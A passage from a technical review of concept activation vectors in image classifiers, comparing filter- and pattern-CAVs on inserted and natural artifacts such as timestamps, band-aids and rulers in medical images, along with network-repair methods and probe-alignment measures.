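|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (Case A) | – | yes | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| (0, 2) (Case B) | 80% / 20% | no | 0.64 | 0.99 |
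| (0, 2) | 98% / 2% | no | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| (0, 2) | 100% / 0% | no | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (2, 2) | 80% / 20% | no | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| (0, 2) | 55% / 45% | yes | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| (0, 2) | 60% / 40% | yes | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2) | 80% / 20% | yes | 0.64 | 0.95 |

With glare present, a fairly weak association between the ruler and the second concept is enough to change which method does better. The pattern-CAV is slightly ahead when the second concept appears in 55% of the photographs with a ruler and 45% of the others, but behind when the figures are 60% and 40%. But if the second concept's direction overlaps with the ruler's, as (2, 2) does, the pattern-CAV keeps a narrow lead even at 80% and 20%.

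The example also shows a risk of tuning a method on inserted concepts. Filter-CAVs usually include a penalty on large weights, whose strength engineers must choose. In least squares with a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, the filter-CAV is proportional to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, its direction approaches that of $d$, the pattern-CAV. A penalty of 1 raises the filter-CAV's cosine in Case A from 0.77 to 0.95 but lowers it in Case B from 0.99 to 0.80. An engineer who chose the penalty using randomly inserted watermarks would pick a setting that does worse on concepts that occur together.

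### Evidence that CAVs mix concepts

Case B is a practical concern for people who repair networks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading features. They prefer pattern-CAVs for their robustness to noise, but warn that if the misleading feature is correlated with the features that define the class, the pattern-CAV will point along a mixture of the two. They advise computing the CAV from images of a single class.

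This works if the class explains the whole association. Suppose rulers and large moles occur together only because both are more common in melanoma photographs. Among melanomas alone, large moles are then equally common with and without a ruler, and the mean difference is again the true direction. If staff also tend to use rulers for larger melanomas, some of the mixing remains. Suppose 90% of the melanomas with a ruler have large moles, compared with 70% of those without. The mean difference in the example would then be (1, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.93 with the true direction.

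The advice also applies to inserted artifacts such as Pahde and colleagues' timestamps, which appear only on melanomas. The timestamped images are a random sample of the melanomas but not of the whole dataset, so a mean difference computed against the whole dataset would include whatever distinguishes melanomas from other lesions. Random insertion therefore creates ideal conditions for the pattern-CAV only if the comparison group comes from the same class.

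Delzer and Bender's warning is theoretical, but Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) provide measurements in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They computed pattern-CAVs for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", had CAVs pointing in similar directions. The formula predicts this. In Case B, if half the photographs have rulers, the pattern-CAVs for "ruler" and "large mole" have a cosine of 0.92, although the concepts add vectors at right angles. Erogullari and colleagues also ran a controlled version with FunnyBirds, in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had the same type of tail.

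Similar CAVs aren't necessarily wrong, however. A network trained on photographs in which beards and moustaches occur together may really represent the two along similar directions. Researchers would need to compare each CAV with its ground-truth direction to find out how much of the similarity comes from the network and how much from the way the CAVs were computed.

As a remedy, Erogullari and colleagues propose computing all the CAVs together and penalising any pair that isn't perpendicular. In their experiments the CAVs became almost perpendicular while their AUROC stayed nearly the same. They used AUROC to check whether a CAV still points in the right direction, but this is a weak check, because in Case A the tilted filter-CAV has a better AUROC than the true direction. Forcing CAVs to be perpendicular will also introduce error wherever the network's own directions aren't perpendicular.

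### Is the cosine test circular?

Random insertion raises another problem, which concerns the test itself. Averaged over all pairs of photographs, the ground-truth direction is

$$E[a(x^+)] - E[a(x^-)]$$

If a program chooses at random which photographs get the watermark, the photographs with and without it are fair samples of all the possible $x^+$ and $x^-$, respectively. The average paired difference, used as the answer key, is then expected to equal the pattern-CAV, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, because both estimate the same quantity.

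The match isn't quite exact because the score is an average of cosines. The bound on the average cosine implies that the direction of $\bar{u}$, the mean of the length-1 shifts, gets the highest possible score. This direction can differ from that of $d$ if the watermark shifts some photographs much further than others. But if the shifts have similar lengths, no other method can do noticeably better than the pattern-CAV once there are enough examples, so the experiment could hardly have favoured a different method.

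Pahde and colleagues still have a good reason for their choice of ground truth. TCAV and related methods are meant to estimate what would happen if the concept were added to an input, so the obvious standard is the change that occurs when someone adds it. The same reasoning applies in randomised medical trials, where the difference between two group averages estimates a drug's effect because patients were assigned to receive it at random. The pattern-CAV does well under random insertion because it estimates the effect of adding the watermark. The measured cosines also provide information that the formulas don't, such as how far a filter-CAV strays in a real network and how many examples the pattern-CAV needs.

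Repairing the network with each CAV is a separate check, because neither the repair nor the accuracy afterwards on images with the artifact uses the paired differences. The pattern-CAV also performed better or about as well in most of these comparisons. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, and probably better evidence for the pattern-CAV than the cosines are. However, the TCAV score that Pahde and colleagues report after the repair is not independent, because they compute it along the ground-truth direction, which depends on the paired differences.

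Removal tests on inserted artifacts don't address co-occurrence, because the artifact is still random within its class. In a clinic, repairing a network with a CAV that mixes "ruler" with "large mole" could make the network ignore rulers but also judge moles less accurately. To detect this, an engineer would have to check how the repaired network responds to mole size as well as to rulers.

### Position, appearance, contrast and labels

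Watermarks differ from natural concepts in other ways that can affect a comparison, and not all of them help the pattern-CAV.

A program usually prints a watermark in the same place every time. Delzer and Bender put theirs in the bottom right corner of every CelebA photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. The image networks in these tests preserve position. A layer's activation may be a 7 × 7 grid, with the same set of features computed at each position. If a CAV has a separate weight for every feature at every position, one direction can describe a watermark in a fixed corner, because it always changes the same part of the grid. A ruler that is equally likely to be at any of the 49 positions produces 49 different shifts, all at right angles to one another. Their mean has length $1/\sqrt{49}$, so no such CAV, whether a filter or a pattern, can reach an average cosine above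 0.14 with these shifts.

Delzer and Bender describe how to discard position by replacing each feature's grid with its maximum or mean before computing the CAV. *Probing the Probes* likewise modifies CAVs so that they don't depend on where a feature appears. The advantage of such methods can't be seen when the watermark's position is fixed. This argument is geometric, and the real effect is likely to be smaller because a ruler covers several positions at once and neighbouring positions in a network overlap.

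Inserting identical watermarks favours any method that represents a concept with a single direction, because near copies tend to shift activations in much the same way. If two equally common styles of ruler shifted activations at right angles to each other, a single direction could have an average cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with those shifts. Identical copies also can't show the benefit of concept activation regions' flexibility. A mark that repeats exactly may also be easier to find without labels. Pahde and colleagues tried an unsupervised method on their timestamps, and the best direction it found was closer to the ground truth than the SVM's filter-CAV, though not as close as the pattern-CAV. It is unknown whether the repetition was the reason. Researchers could test the effect of appearance by varying the timestamps' fonts, colours and sizes while still inserting them at random.

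High contrast can hide the pattern-CAV's main weakness, which is detection. When the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC of a direction $w$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Case A this gives 0.82 for the pattern-CAV and 0.95 for the filter-CAV, a difference that would matter to an engineer looking for rulers. If the ruler's effect on the activations were four times as strong, both would exceed 0.999. The cosines would still be 1 and 0.77, because the strength of the concept changes the length of $d$ but not its direction. A benchmark with very conspicuous watermarks could therefore show the pattern-CAV winning on direction and tying on detection, when the filter-CAV would be clearly better at detecting a fainter concept. This too is a calculation and not a measurement.

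There is some experimental evidence that plentiful, exact labels mainly help filter-CAVs. For a layer with 512 neurons, the pattern-CAV requires 512 mean differences. A least-squares filter-CAV also depends on the covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries, and estimating these well takes many more examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that a CAV taken from a classifier depends on both which examples are sampled and randomness in training. When Pahde and colleagues computed the CAVs from fewer timestamped images, the pattern-CAV stayed closer to the ground truth than the filter-CAVs did. When they mislabelled a growing share of clean images as timestamped, the filter-CAVs deteriorated rapidly and the pattern-CAV hardly changed. They ran both tests on one layer of one network, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But a filter-CAV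 will probably do worse for an engineer with 50 labelled rulers than it did in a benchmark with thousands of inserted ones.

The pattern-CAV is robust to these mistakes because they were random. If a random 20% of the photographs labelled "ruler" have no ruler, the mean difference becomes 20% shorter but keeps its direction. Human annotators' mistakes are rarely this random. If annotators mostly overlook rulers on dark skin, the "ruler" label becomes correlated with skin tone, and the pattern-CAV takes on part of the skin-tone direction, as it did with the mole direction in Case B.

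## Do the same methods win on inserted and on natural image artifacts?

CAVs usually beat single neurons at finding artifacts in medical images, whether the artifacts were inserted or natural. Results were less consistent for repairing networks. The pattern-CAV had a large lead over filter-CAVs on inserted timestamps, but its lead was two points or less on natural band-aids and rulers. On one network, repair with the pattern-CAV made accuracy on images with band-aids worse than no repair.

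Most of the evidence comes from two studies by overlapping teams. *Navigating Neural Space* compares filter-CAVs with pattern-CAVs, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* compares single neurons with filter-CAVs. Both studies use inserted and natural artifacts, but neither runs all of its tests on both types.

### The pattern-CAV's clearest wins

In the first study, Pahde and colleagues computed CAVs at each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers for timestamps, brightened X-rays and computer-drawn birds. In all three cases, the pattern-CAV was closer to the ground-truth direction at every layer, while the filter-CAV separated the images better. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed the same trends. Putting the neurons on a common scale helped the filter-CAVs, but the pattern-CAV still had the higher cosine similarity on both medical datasets. The choice of layer and the lack of scaling therefore don't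 explain the pattern-CAV's closer match to the ground-truth direction.

Pahde and colleagues didn't report the cosine or AUROC of CAVs for real band-aids, rulers or skin markings. Random insertion also favours the pattern-CAV on this measure, so a win on inserted artifacts is weak evidence that it would win on artifacts that occur together with other concepts.

Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV scores on the birds by measuring how far the score for each class's defining part was from the neutral 0.5. The pattern-CAV reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on all three networks, while the filter-CAVs reached it only on ResNet18.

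The reason seems to be that TCAV's dot product $S(x)$ sums contributions from every position in a layer's grid. A wing covers only some of these positions, but a filter-CAV also has sizeable weights elsewhere, so noise from the background can outweigh the wing's contribution. In VGG16, this made the total negative for some birds whose wing should have counted in favour of their class. ResNet18 was sensitive to the concept across the whole 7 × 7 grid, so the noise had less effect. Whether the type of CAV matters therefore depends on the network, even on rendered images.

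### Repair by penalising a direction

To repair networks, Pahde and colleagues used Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). It continues training the network with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{class}}(x) + \lambda \left(\nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The first term penalises wrong diagnoses as usual. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity $S(x)$ that TCAV uses, so the second term penalises the network if a small step along the CAV $v$ would change its output. Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises the artifact's influence relative to wrong diagnoses.

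The two-neuron example of the ruler and the glare shows that a repair with the wrong direction can reduce the penalty to zero without stopping the network from using the ruler. Suppose the gradient of the melanoma score is $(g_1, g_2)$. With the true direction (1, 0), the penalty is $g_1^2$, which is zero only if the network ignores the ruler. With the filter-CAV (1, −1), the penalty is $(g_1 - g_2)^2$. This penalty is zero for a network with the gradient (1, 1), although that network still uses the ruler and also responds to glare.

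Pahde and colleagues ran this training for ten passes through the data, at a tenth of the original learning rate. They chose $\lambda$ from values between $10^5$ and $5 \times 10^9$ using separate validation images. They compared the pattern-CAV with four filter-CAVs, one each from an SVM and logistic, ridge and lasso regression.

### Timestamps against band-aids

After each repair, Pahde and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test images and on a biased test set with the artifact in every image. They also measured artifact relevance, the share of the output score attributed to the artifact's pixels. They computed it with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels.

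The table compares results for the inserted timestamp and the natural band-aid. Of the four filter-CAVs, it includes only logistic regression, because that method had the best biased accuracy or came within a point of the best in all six cases.

| Network | Repair | Biased accuracy, timestamp | Biased accuracy, band-aid | Relevance, timestamp | Relevance, band-aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 28% | 75% | 62% | 51% |
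| | logistic filter-CAV | 37% | 78% | 54% | 43% |
| | pattern-CAV | 69% | 79% | 26% | 31% |
| ResNet18 | none | 54% | 79% | 30% | 26% |
| | logistic filter-CAV | 60% | 79% | 29% | 26% |
| | pattern-CAV | 73% | 79% | 28% | 26% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 55% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| | logistic filter-CAV | 54% | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| | pattern-CAV | 61% | 79% | 52% | 34% |

VGG16 provides the best evidence that the pattern-CAV's advantage carries over to natural artifacts. The repair cut the relevance of band-aids by 20 points with the pattern-CAV and by 8 with the logistic filter-CAV. But the pattern-CAV's lead in accuracy fell from 32 points on timestamps to one on band-aids, and the standard errors on the timestamp images were about one point. Pahde and colleagues also repaired VGG16 for two other natural artifacts, rulers and ink from skin markers. For rulers, the pattern-CAV raised biased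 accuracy from 72% to 79%, compared with 77% for the best filter-CAVs. For ink, accuracy stayed at 75% with every CAV.

On ResNet18, all five CAVs tied at 79% on band-aids. Pahde and colleagues attribute such ties to the small effect of band-aids on this network and on EfficientNet-B0, which leaves little for any method to repair. Without repair, pasting band-aids onto the test images lowered each network's accuracy by only five points, whereas timestamps lowered it by 30 and 32.

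The CAVs may also have tied because the band-aid repair was too weak to change the network much, whichever direction it used. For timestamps on ResNet18, the pattern-CAV and two of the filter-CAVs ended up with the highest available repair strength $\lambda$. For band-aids, every CAV ended up with one of the two lowest values. The network's relevance on band-aids was 26% both before and after the repair.

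EfficientNet-B0 is the only case in the table where the pattern-CAV lost. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 79% on images with band-aids and from 87% to 84% on clean images, so the gap between them stayed at five points. This suggests that the repair removed something useful for diagnosis rather than making the network rely more on band-aids. A possible cause is that the pattern-CAV mixed band-aids with another concept. Pahde and colleagues report in the medical study that band-aids in this dataset occur only with melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles). A mean difference computed against other kinds of lesion would therefore include features of moles as well as band-aids.

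Repairs for inserted artifacts can be costly too. With the pattern-CAV, ResNet18's accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% in the timestamp experiment, while its accuracy on timestamped images rose from 54% to 73%. If a share $p$ of a clinic's images have timestamps, the repair raises overall accuracy only when

$$0.76(1-p) + 0.73p > 0.84(1-p) + 0.54p$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 30%. The repair could still be worthwhile below that share if mistakes on timestamped images are especially dangerous, but biased accuracy alone would make the decision look easier than it is.

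The pattern-CAV doesn't always win on inserted artifacts either. For brightened X-rays on ResNet18, it raised biased accuracy from 48% to 67%, but the logistic filter-CAV reached 74% and the SVM 73%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may be correlated with the brightness direction. On the other two networks, the pattern-CAV worked best for the same artifact.

### How natural was the band-aid test?

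The band-aids in the training images were real, but Pahde and colleagues used computed masks to paste band-aids into the biased test set. The evaluation therefore uses inserted artifacts to test an association that the model learned from natural ones.

Errors in the masks could hide a difference between methods. A mask that cuts off half of a band-aid makes the artifact weaker. A pasted band-aid that covers the lesion removes the evidence for the diagnosis, which no method can recover. If band-aids often covered the lesion, 79% could be close to the best possible score, and the methods would tie however well they had removed the network's reliance on band-aids.

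The medical study indicates how inaccurate computed masks can be. Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to locate two inserted artifacts whose true outlines they knew. At the best layer, the overlap between the computed and true regions was 68% of their combined area for timestamps but only 16% for a black circle that imitates the view through a microscope. The networks had reacted to the edge of the circle, not the whole dark area. The overlap for the natural band-aids is unknown because the data has no true outlines for them.

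A better test would use photographs with real band-aids, but the dataset has none that show malignant lesions. An engineer would need to collect such photographs to find out whether the repair prevents the dangerous error.

### Searching for artifacts in medical images

Detection is easier to test on natural artifacts because it only requires labels. In the medical study, Pahde and colleagues tried to find six artifacts in three image collections. They inserted the black circle into skin photographs, timestamps into images of the digestive tract, and extra brightness into chest X-rays. The other three were natural artifacts, with band-aids and rulers in the skin photographs and pacemakers in the X-rays.

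They ranked unseen images by an SVM filter-CAV and, separately, by the single neuron that had worked best on validation images. They repeated this at four layers of VGG16, four stages of ResNet50 and the last layer of a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Besides AUROC, they reported average precision. To compute it, one goes down the ranked list, notes at each image with the artifact what share of the images so far contain it, and averages these shares. When artifacts are rare, average precision is closer to an engineer's experience. The best neuron for band-aids in VGG16's last convolutional layer had an AUROC of 0.97 but an average precision of 0.32. Even a small percentage of false alarms among thousands of images without a band-aid can outnumber the images with one.

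| Artifact | Kind | Neuron, mean of nine layers | CAV, mean of nine layers | Neuron, best layer | CAV, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | inserted | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Black circle | inserted | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Timestamp | inserted | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Band-aid | natural | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Ruler | natural | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
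| Pacemaker | natural | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The table shows average precision. Across the individual layers, the CAV beat the neuron in 24 of 27 comparisons on inserted artifacts and in 26 of 27 on natural ones, and the average gap was somewhat larger on natural artifacts. An engineer who relied on the ranking on inserted artifacts would usually have chosen correctly in these comparisons.

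Pacemakers are the exception, because one neuron at the last stage of ResNet50 reached an average precision of 0.95, better than the CAV at any layer of any network. That neuron may respond almost exclusively to pacemakers, in which case an SVM that combines it with many other neurons could add more noise than information. An engineer would have to test both single neurons and CAVs on labelled pacemakers to discover that the single neuron works better.

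The choice of layer carried over from inserted to natural artifacts less well than the choice of method. For brightness, the CAV's average precision was at least 0.97 at every layer, so the layer would seem to hardly matter in a test on brightened X-rays. For pacemakers in the same collection, the CAV's average precision was 0.16 at VGG16's fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth. Timestamps would have been even more misleading, because on VGG16 they were easiest to find at the fourth layer, where pacemakers were hardest to find.

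Imperfect labels affect these figures. Pahde and colleagues found rulers that annotators had missed in some of the highest-scoring photographs without a ruler label. In the data with inserted artifacts, some images counted as clean already contained natural artifacts that looked like the inserted circle or timestamp, and these also scored high. The program records exactly where it inserted a timestamp, but this record omits images that already had one.

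The study left pattern-CAVs out of this comparison because Pahde and colleagues expected SVMs to be better at detection. Their earlier results support this for inserted concepts. Neither study tested whether filter-CAVs also beat pattern-CAVs at finding naturally occurring rulers or pacemakers.

### Other ways to repair a network

The medical study also compared several repair methods, but only on inserted artifacts. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalises the network for being sensitive to pixels inside a mask of the artifact, and uses no CAV. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the component along the CAV from each activation while the network runs, and needs no further training. Its reactive version removes it only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV indicates that the artifact is present.

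Pahde and colleagues added the black circle to every skin photograph in the test set and measured accuracy after each repair. For RRR, they used masks that show exactly where the circle is.

| Network | No repair | RRR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 73% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| ResNet50 | 28% | 51% | 76% | 59% | 60% |
| ViT | 27% | 59% | 31% | 30% | 30% |

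The best method changes with the network, even when the artifact and the data stay the same. RRR was the best method on VGG16 and the worst on ResNet50. On the vision transformer, the CAV-based methods barely helped. A ranking obtained on one network with synthetic artifacts may therefore not hold on another, even when both are tested only on synthetic artifacts.

Exact masks also give RRR an advantage it wouldn't have on natural artifacts. With automatically computed masks, it did about as well on VGG16 (70% to 73%) but worse on ResNet50 (43% to 44%). P-ClArC can reduce accuracy on images without the artifact. On clean skin photographs, it cut VGG16's accuracy from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%. Pahde and colleagues attribute a smaller loss on X-rays to "collateral damage", meaning it also suppresses useful concepts that the network represents along similar directions.

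Delzer and Bender compared a wider range of repair methods on synthetic and real-world datasets. To imitate safety-critical uses, they kept the training sets small and made the misleading feature a very strong predictor of the class. Besides RR-ClArC and P-ClArC, they tested two methods that don't rely on explanations of the network. Group DRO trains the network to do well on the group of images where it performs worst, such as melanomas without a timestamp. Deep Feature Reweighting refits only the last layer, on a small set with equally many images from each group.

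They also tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates altered versions of training images to find out what the network relies on, and adds them to the training data to break the misleading association. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved the networks most consistently. It doesn't use a CAV, so the choice between filter and pattern matters less to an engineer who can generate realistic altered images.

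The real-world datasets contain real images, but Delzer and Bender still controlled how the misleading feature was associated with the classes, as they did with their watermark in CelebA. They made two "poisoned" versions of every dataset, which differ in how that feature is distributed across the classes.

Delzer and Bender's practical findings are more directly relevant to natural artifacts. Most of the methods need labels for which images contain the misleading feature, and labelling by hand is often infeasible, so they also tried labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters images by the parts the network relied on. It had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. They also found that validation sets contained too few images from the rare groups to choose settings reliably. This affects RR-ClArC because its $\lambda$ has to be chosen. Researchers who insert timestamps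 can add them to as many validation images of every class as they like, but if natural band-aids appear only on benign moles, an engineer has no validation images of malignant lesions with band-aids unless she makes them.

### Two directions for one concept

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) proposes a method that learns both a filter and a pattern for each concept without concept labels, so an engineer may not have to choose between them. The decoding direction serves as the filter and finds where in an image the concept is present. The encoding direction serves as the pattern and describes how the activation changes when the concept becomes stronger.

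If the encoding direction is $s$ and a distractor lies along $d$, the ideal decoding direction $w$ satisfies

$$w \cdot s = 1, \qquad w \cdot d = 0$$

so it reads out the strength of the concept and ignores the distractor. In the ruler and glare example, $s$ is (1, 0), $d$ is (1, 1) and $w$ is (1, −1). Doumanoglou and colleagues also combine the two to estimate how much a concept at each position in an image contributes to the prediction. The decoding direction supplies the amount of the concept at that position, and the encoding direction supplies its effect on the class.

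They tested the method on synthetic and natural data, but with different measures. In the synthetic data, they knew both directions for every concept, and the method could recover them. Natural photographs have no known directions to recover, so they used a labelled dataset to measure how well each decoding direction outlines a nameable concept, such as sky or a boat. Their method often did substantially better than principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, two standard ways to split activations into components without labels.

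The result on natural images shows that the directions correspond to things people recognise, which is useful, but it can't confirm that the encoding directions are correct. They may not be, because Doumanoglou and colleagues' model of activations, like the argument for the pattern-CAV, assumes that distractors are independent of the concept. A method could therefore recover every direction in the synthetic data and still mix "ruler" with "large mole" in photographs. Doumanoglou and colleagues also show that their directions can correct a network's flawed behaviour, but only in a toy setting.

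### How much could artifact strength explain?

Timestamps and band-aids differ in how they got into the images and in how much they reduce the network's accuracy. A rough calculation can separate these two effects. On VGG16, timestamps lowered accuracy by 54 points before any repair. The pattern-CAV recovered 41 of these points and the best filter-CAV recovered 9. If each method recovered the same share of the loss for any artifact, the pattern-CAV's expected lead would be 59% of the accuracy lost to that artifact.

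| Artifact on VGG16 | Accuracy lost before repair | Expected lead of pattern-CAV | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (inserted) | 54 points | – | 32 points |
| Band-aid (natural) | 8 points | 4.7 points | 1 point |
| Ruler (natural) | 11 points | 6.5 points | 2 points |
| Skin marker (natural) | 8 points | 4.7 points | 0 points |

On this assumption, strength alone would shrink the lead from 32 points to about five or six, which is most of the change, but the measured leads are even smaller. Part of the remaining difference could come from pasted artifacts that cover the lesion, since no method can recover that loss. Filter-CAVs could also be relatively better on natural artifacts, as they should be when the artifact occurs together with other concepts. The figures are too small and uncertain to decide between these explanations, and the methods may not recover equal shares of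 large and small losses.

For ResNet18, the same calculation predicts a lead of about two points on band-aids, so a weak artifact and a weak repair largely explain the tie there. For EfficientNet-B0, it predicts a lead of about one point, but the pattern-CAV finished three points behind. A weak artifact can make a gap disappear, but it can't by itself make a repair harmful, so this is a real reversal, although it rests on one network and one artifact. The neuron that beat every CAV at finding pacemakers is another reversal. Artifact strength can't explain it either, because both methods ranked the same images.

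A cleaner experiment would fade the inserted timestamps until they lowered VGG16's score by about eight points, as band-aids do, and then repeat the repair. If the pattern-CAV's lead fell to one point, artifact strength would be enough to explain the difference. If the lead stayed near five, the difference would have to come from something else about natural band-aids or from the way the test pasted them.

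## What do concepts in ordinary photographs reveal about probes?

A probe trained on ordinary photographs can detect an object largely by its usual surroundings. Horses often stand on grass, so a "horse" probe can score well by responding to grass. Randomly inserted concepts can't reveal this weakness because they have no usual surroundings. Filter-CAVs did better than pattern-CAVs on every measure of concept alignment on ordinary photographs, while pattern-CAVs had higher cosines on inserted artifacts, a reversal partly due to the measures themselves.

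### A horse probe trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke studied ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their concepts came from Broden, a dataset that combines ADE20k, Pascal and two other image collections and includes outlines of the objects in the images. They kept the 148 objects that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image. For each object, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without, then tested the classifier on 100 of each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

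They then trained a second probe for every object, using only photographs that didn't contain the object according to the annotations. For "horse", they ran the first probe on more photographs without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They labelled these "horse" and trained a new classifier to separate them from the 50 horseless photographs used for the first probe.

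On the same test images, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, which is 31 and 24 points better than guessing. The directions of the first and second probes had a mean cosine of 0.62. For comparison, ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects found in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44.

The "car" probe wrongly accepted images showing roads and buildings, which suggests it had learned to respond to those features. For "building", the sky seemed to matter. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also generated images that match each CAV as closely as possible, and the ones for "car" contained road and vegetation. They conclude that high accuracy doesn't show that a CAV represents its concept.

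If a researcher instead prints a watermark on a random half of the photographs, a probe that responds only to grass, roads or sky will score 50%. A method can therefore do well on this test even if it would rely on grass to find horses. If the watermark is conspicuous, the first probe will also make too few mistakes for the researcher to train a second probe on them.

### What the false positives can't show

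The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both probes used the same 50 negative images. Let $A$ be the average activation of the horse images, $B$ that of the false positives and $C$ that of the shared negatives. The two pattern-CAVs would be $A - C$ and $B - C$. If the three averages differed only by chance, and each had sampling variance $s$ summed over all neurons, the cosine in a large activation space would be about

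$$\frac{E[(A-C)\cdot(B-C)]}{E\lVert A-C\rVert^2} = \frac{s}{2s} = 0.5$$

The experiment used logistic regression, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. A better baseline would replace the false positives with 50 randomly chosen negatives and measure the cosine again. The comparison between "sink" and "toilet" is a fair baseline only if those two probes also shared their negatives.

Shared negatives can't explain the 74%, because chance differences don't help on new images. But there is another way to get both results without any misleading surroundings. In Case A, the invented example with randomly inserted rulers and glare, the filter-CAV is proportional to (0.6, −0.5). With normally distributed noise, the photographs it wrongly accepts differ on average from other photographs without a ruler by a multiple of

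$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.11\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the true direction for "ruler". Given enough examples, a second linear probe would recover the first probe's direction exactly, although nothing in Case A accompanies the ruler. The false-positive experiment therefore shows that a probe's mistakes resemble its successes in activation space. It takes other evidence, such as the generated images of roads, to show that surroundings are the reason.

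The false positives for "dog" raise a different problem, because they seem to share features of living animals. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Roads are spurious for "car" in this sense, but a dog has to be an animal, so the second "dog" probe may have learned part of the concept. The researchers tried to repair the first CAV by subtracting its component along the second. This gave a "car" CAV that produced images with much less road and vegetation, but the same subtraction could remove something essential from "dog".

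### Three ways to measure alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three groups of measures to use alongside ordinary accuracy. The first is accuracy on hard cases, which they create by cutting each object out along its outline and putting it on a random background that doesn't contain the concept. A probe that relies on grass to recognise a horse will do badly on a horse in a street.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for an object lies inside its outline. A probe's output is a sum over the positions in the layer's grid, so each position $p$ has a contribution

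$$\phi_p = \frac{b}{P} + \sum_c v_{c,p}\, a_{c,p}$$

where $c$ runs over the features at that position, $b$ is the classifier's constant term and $P$ is the number of positions. The score is the share of all positive contributions that falls inside the outline.

The third group covers robustness to changes that leave the object in place. They flip the image, remove its colour, add noise or replace the background, and record the change in activation $\Delta_i$ for each image. For a CAV $v$ of length 1 and $n$ images, robustness is

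$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta_i|}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

It equals 1 if every change is at right angles to the CAV.

*Evaluating Concept Representations on Synthetic and Real-World Data* compares filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs with two alternatives. A segmentation-CAV learns to predict from $\phi_p$ whether the object is present at each position, so training it requires object outlines. A mixed CAV is the average of a filter-CAV and a segmentation-CAV. The comparison also includes a position-free version of each, which gives a feature the same weight everywhere in the grid. The table shows means over five runs, with 50 positive and 50 negative training images per concept.

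| CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Filter, position-free | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern, position-free | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
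| Segmentation, position-free | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, position-free | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The position-free segmentation-CAV had the best hard accuracy and was the most robust to all four changes, with scores between 0.991 and 0.998. The ordinary segmentation-CAV had the best segmentation score, which is unsurprising because its training rewards nearly what that score measures. The position-free filter and mixed CAVs tied for the best ordinary accuracy.

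The filter-CAV lost 28 points when the backgrounds changed, which is the best evidence in the study that probes rely on surroundings. Some of the loss may have other causes. Objects on random backgrounds make unusual images, and some of the objects cover little more than 1% of the image. The probe also keeps its old threshold, so if horses score lower without grass, accuracy can fall sharply even though horses still rank above most other images. AUROC on the same images would distinguish lower scores from worse ranking. Hard accuracy is measured on images with inserted objects, much like photographs of moles with band-aids pasted on.

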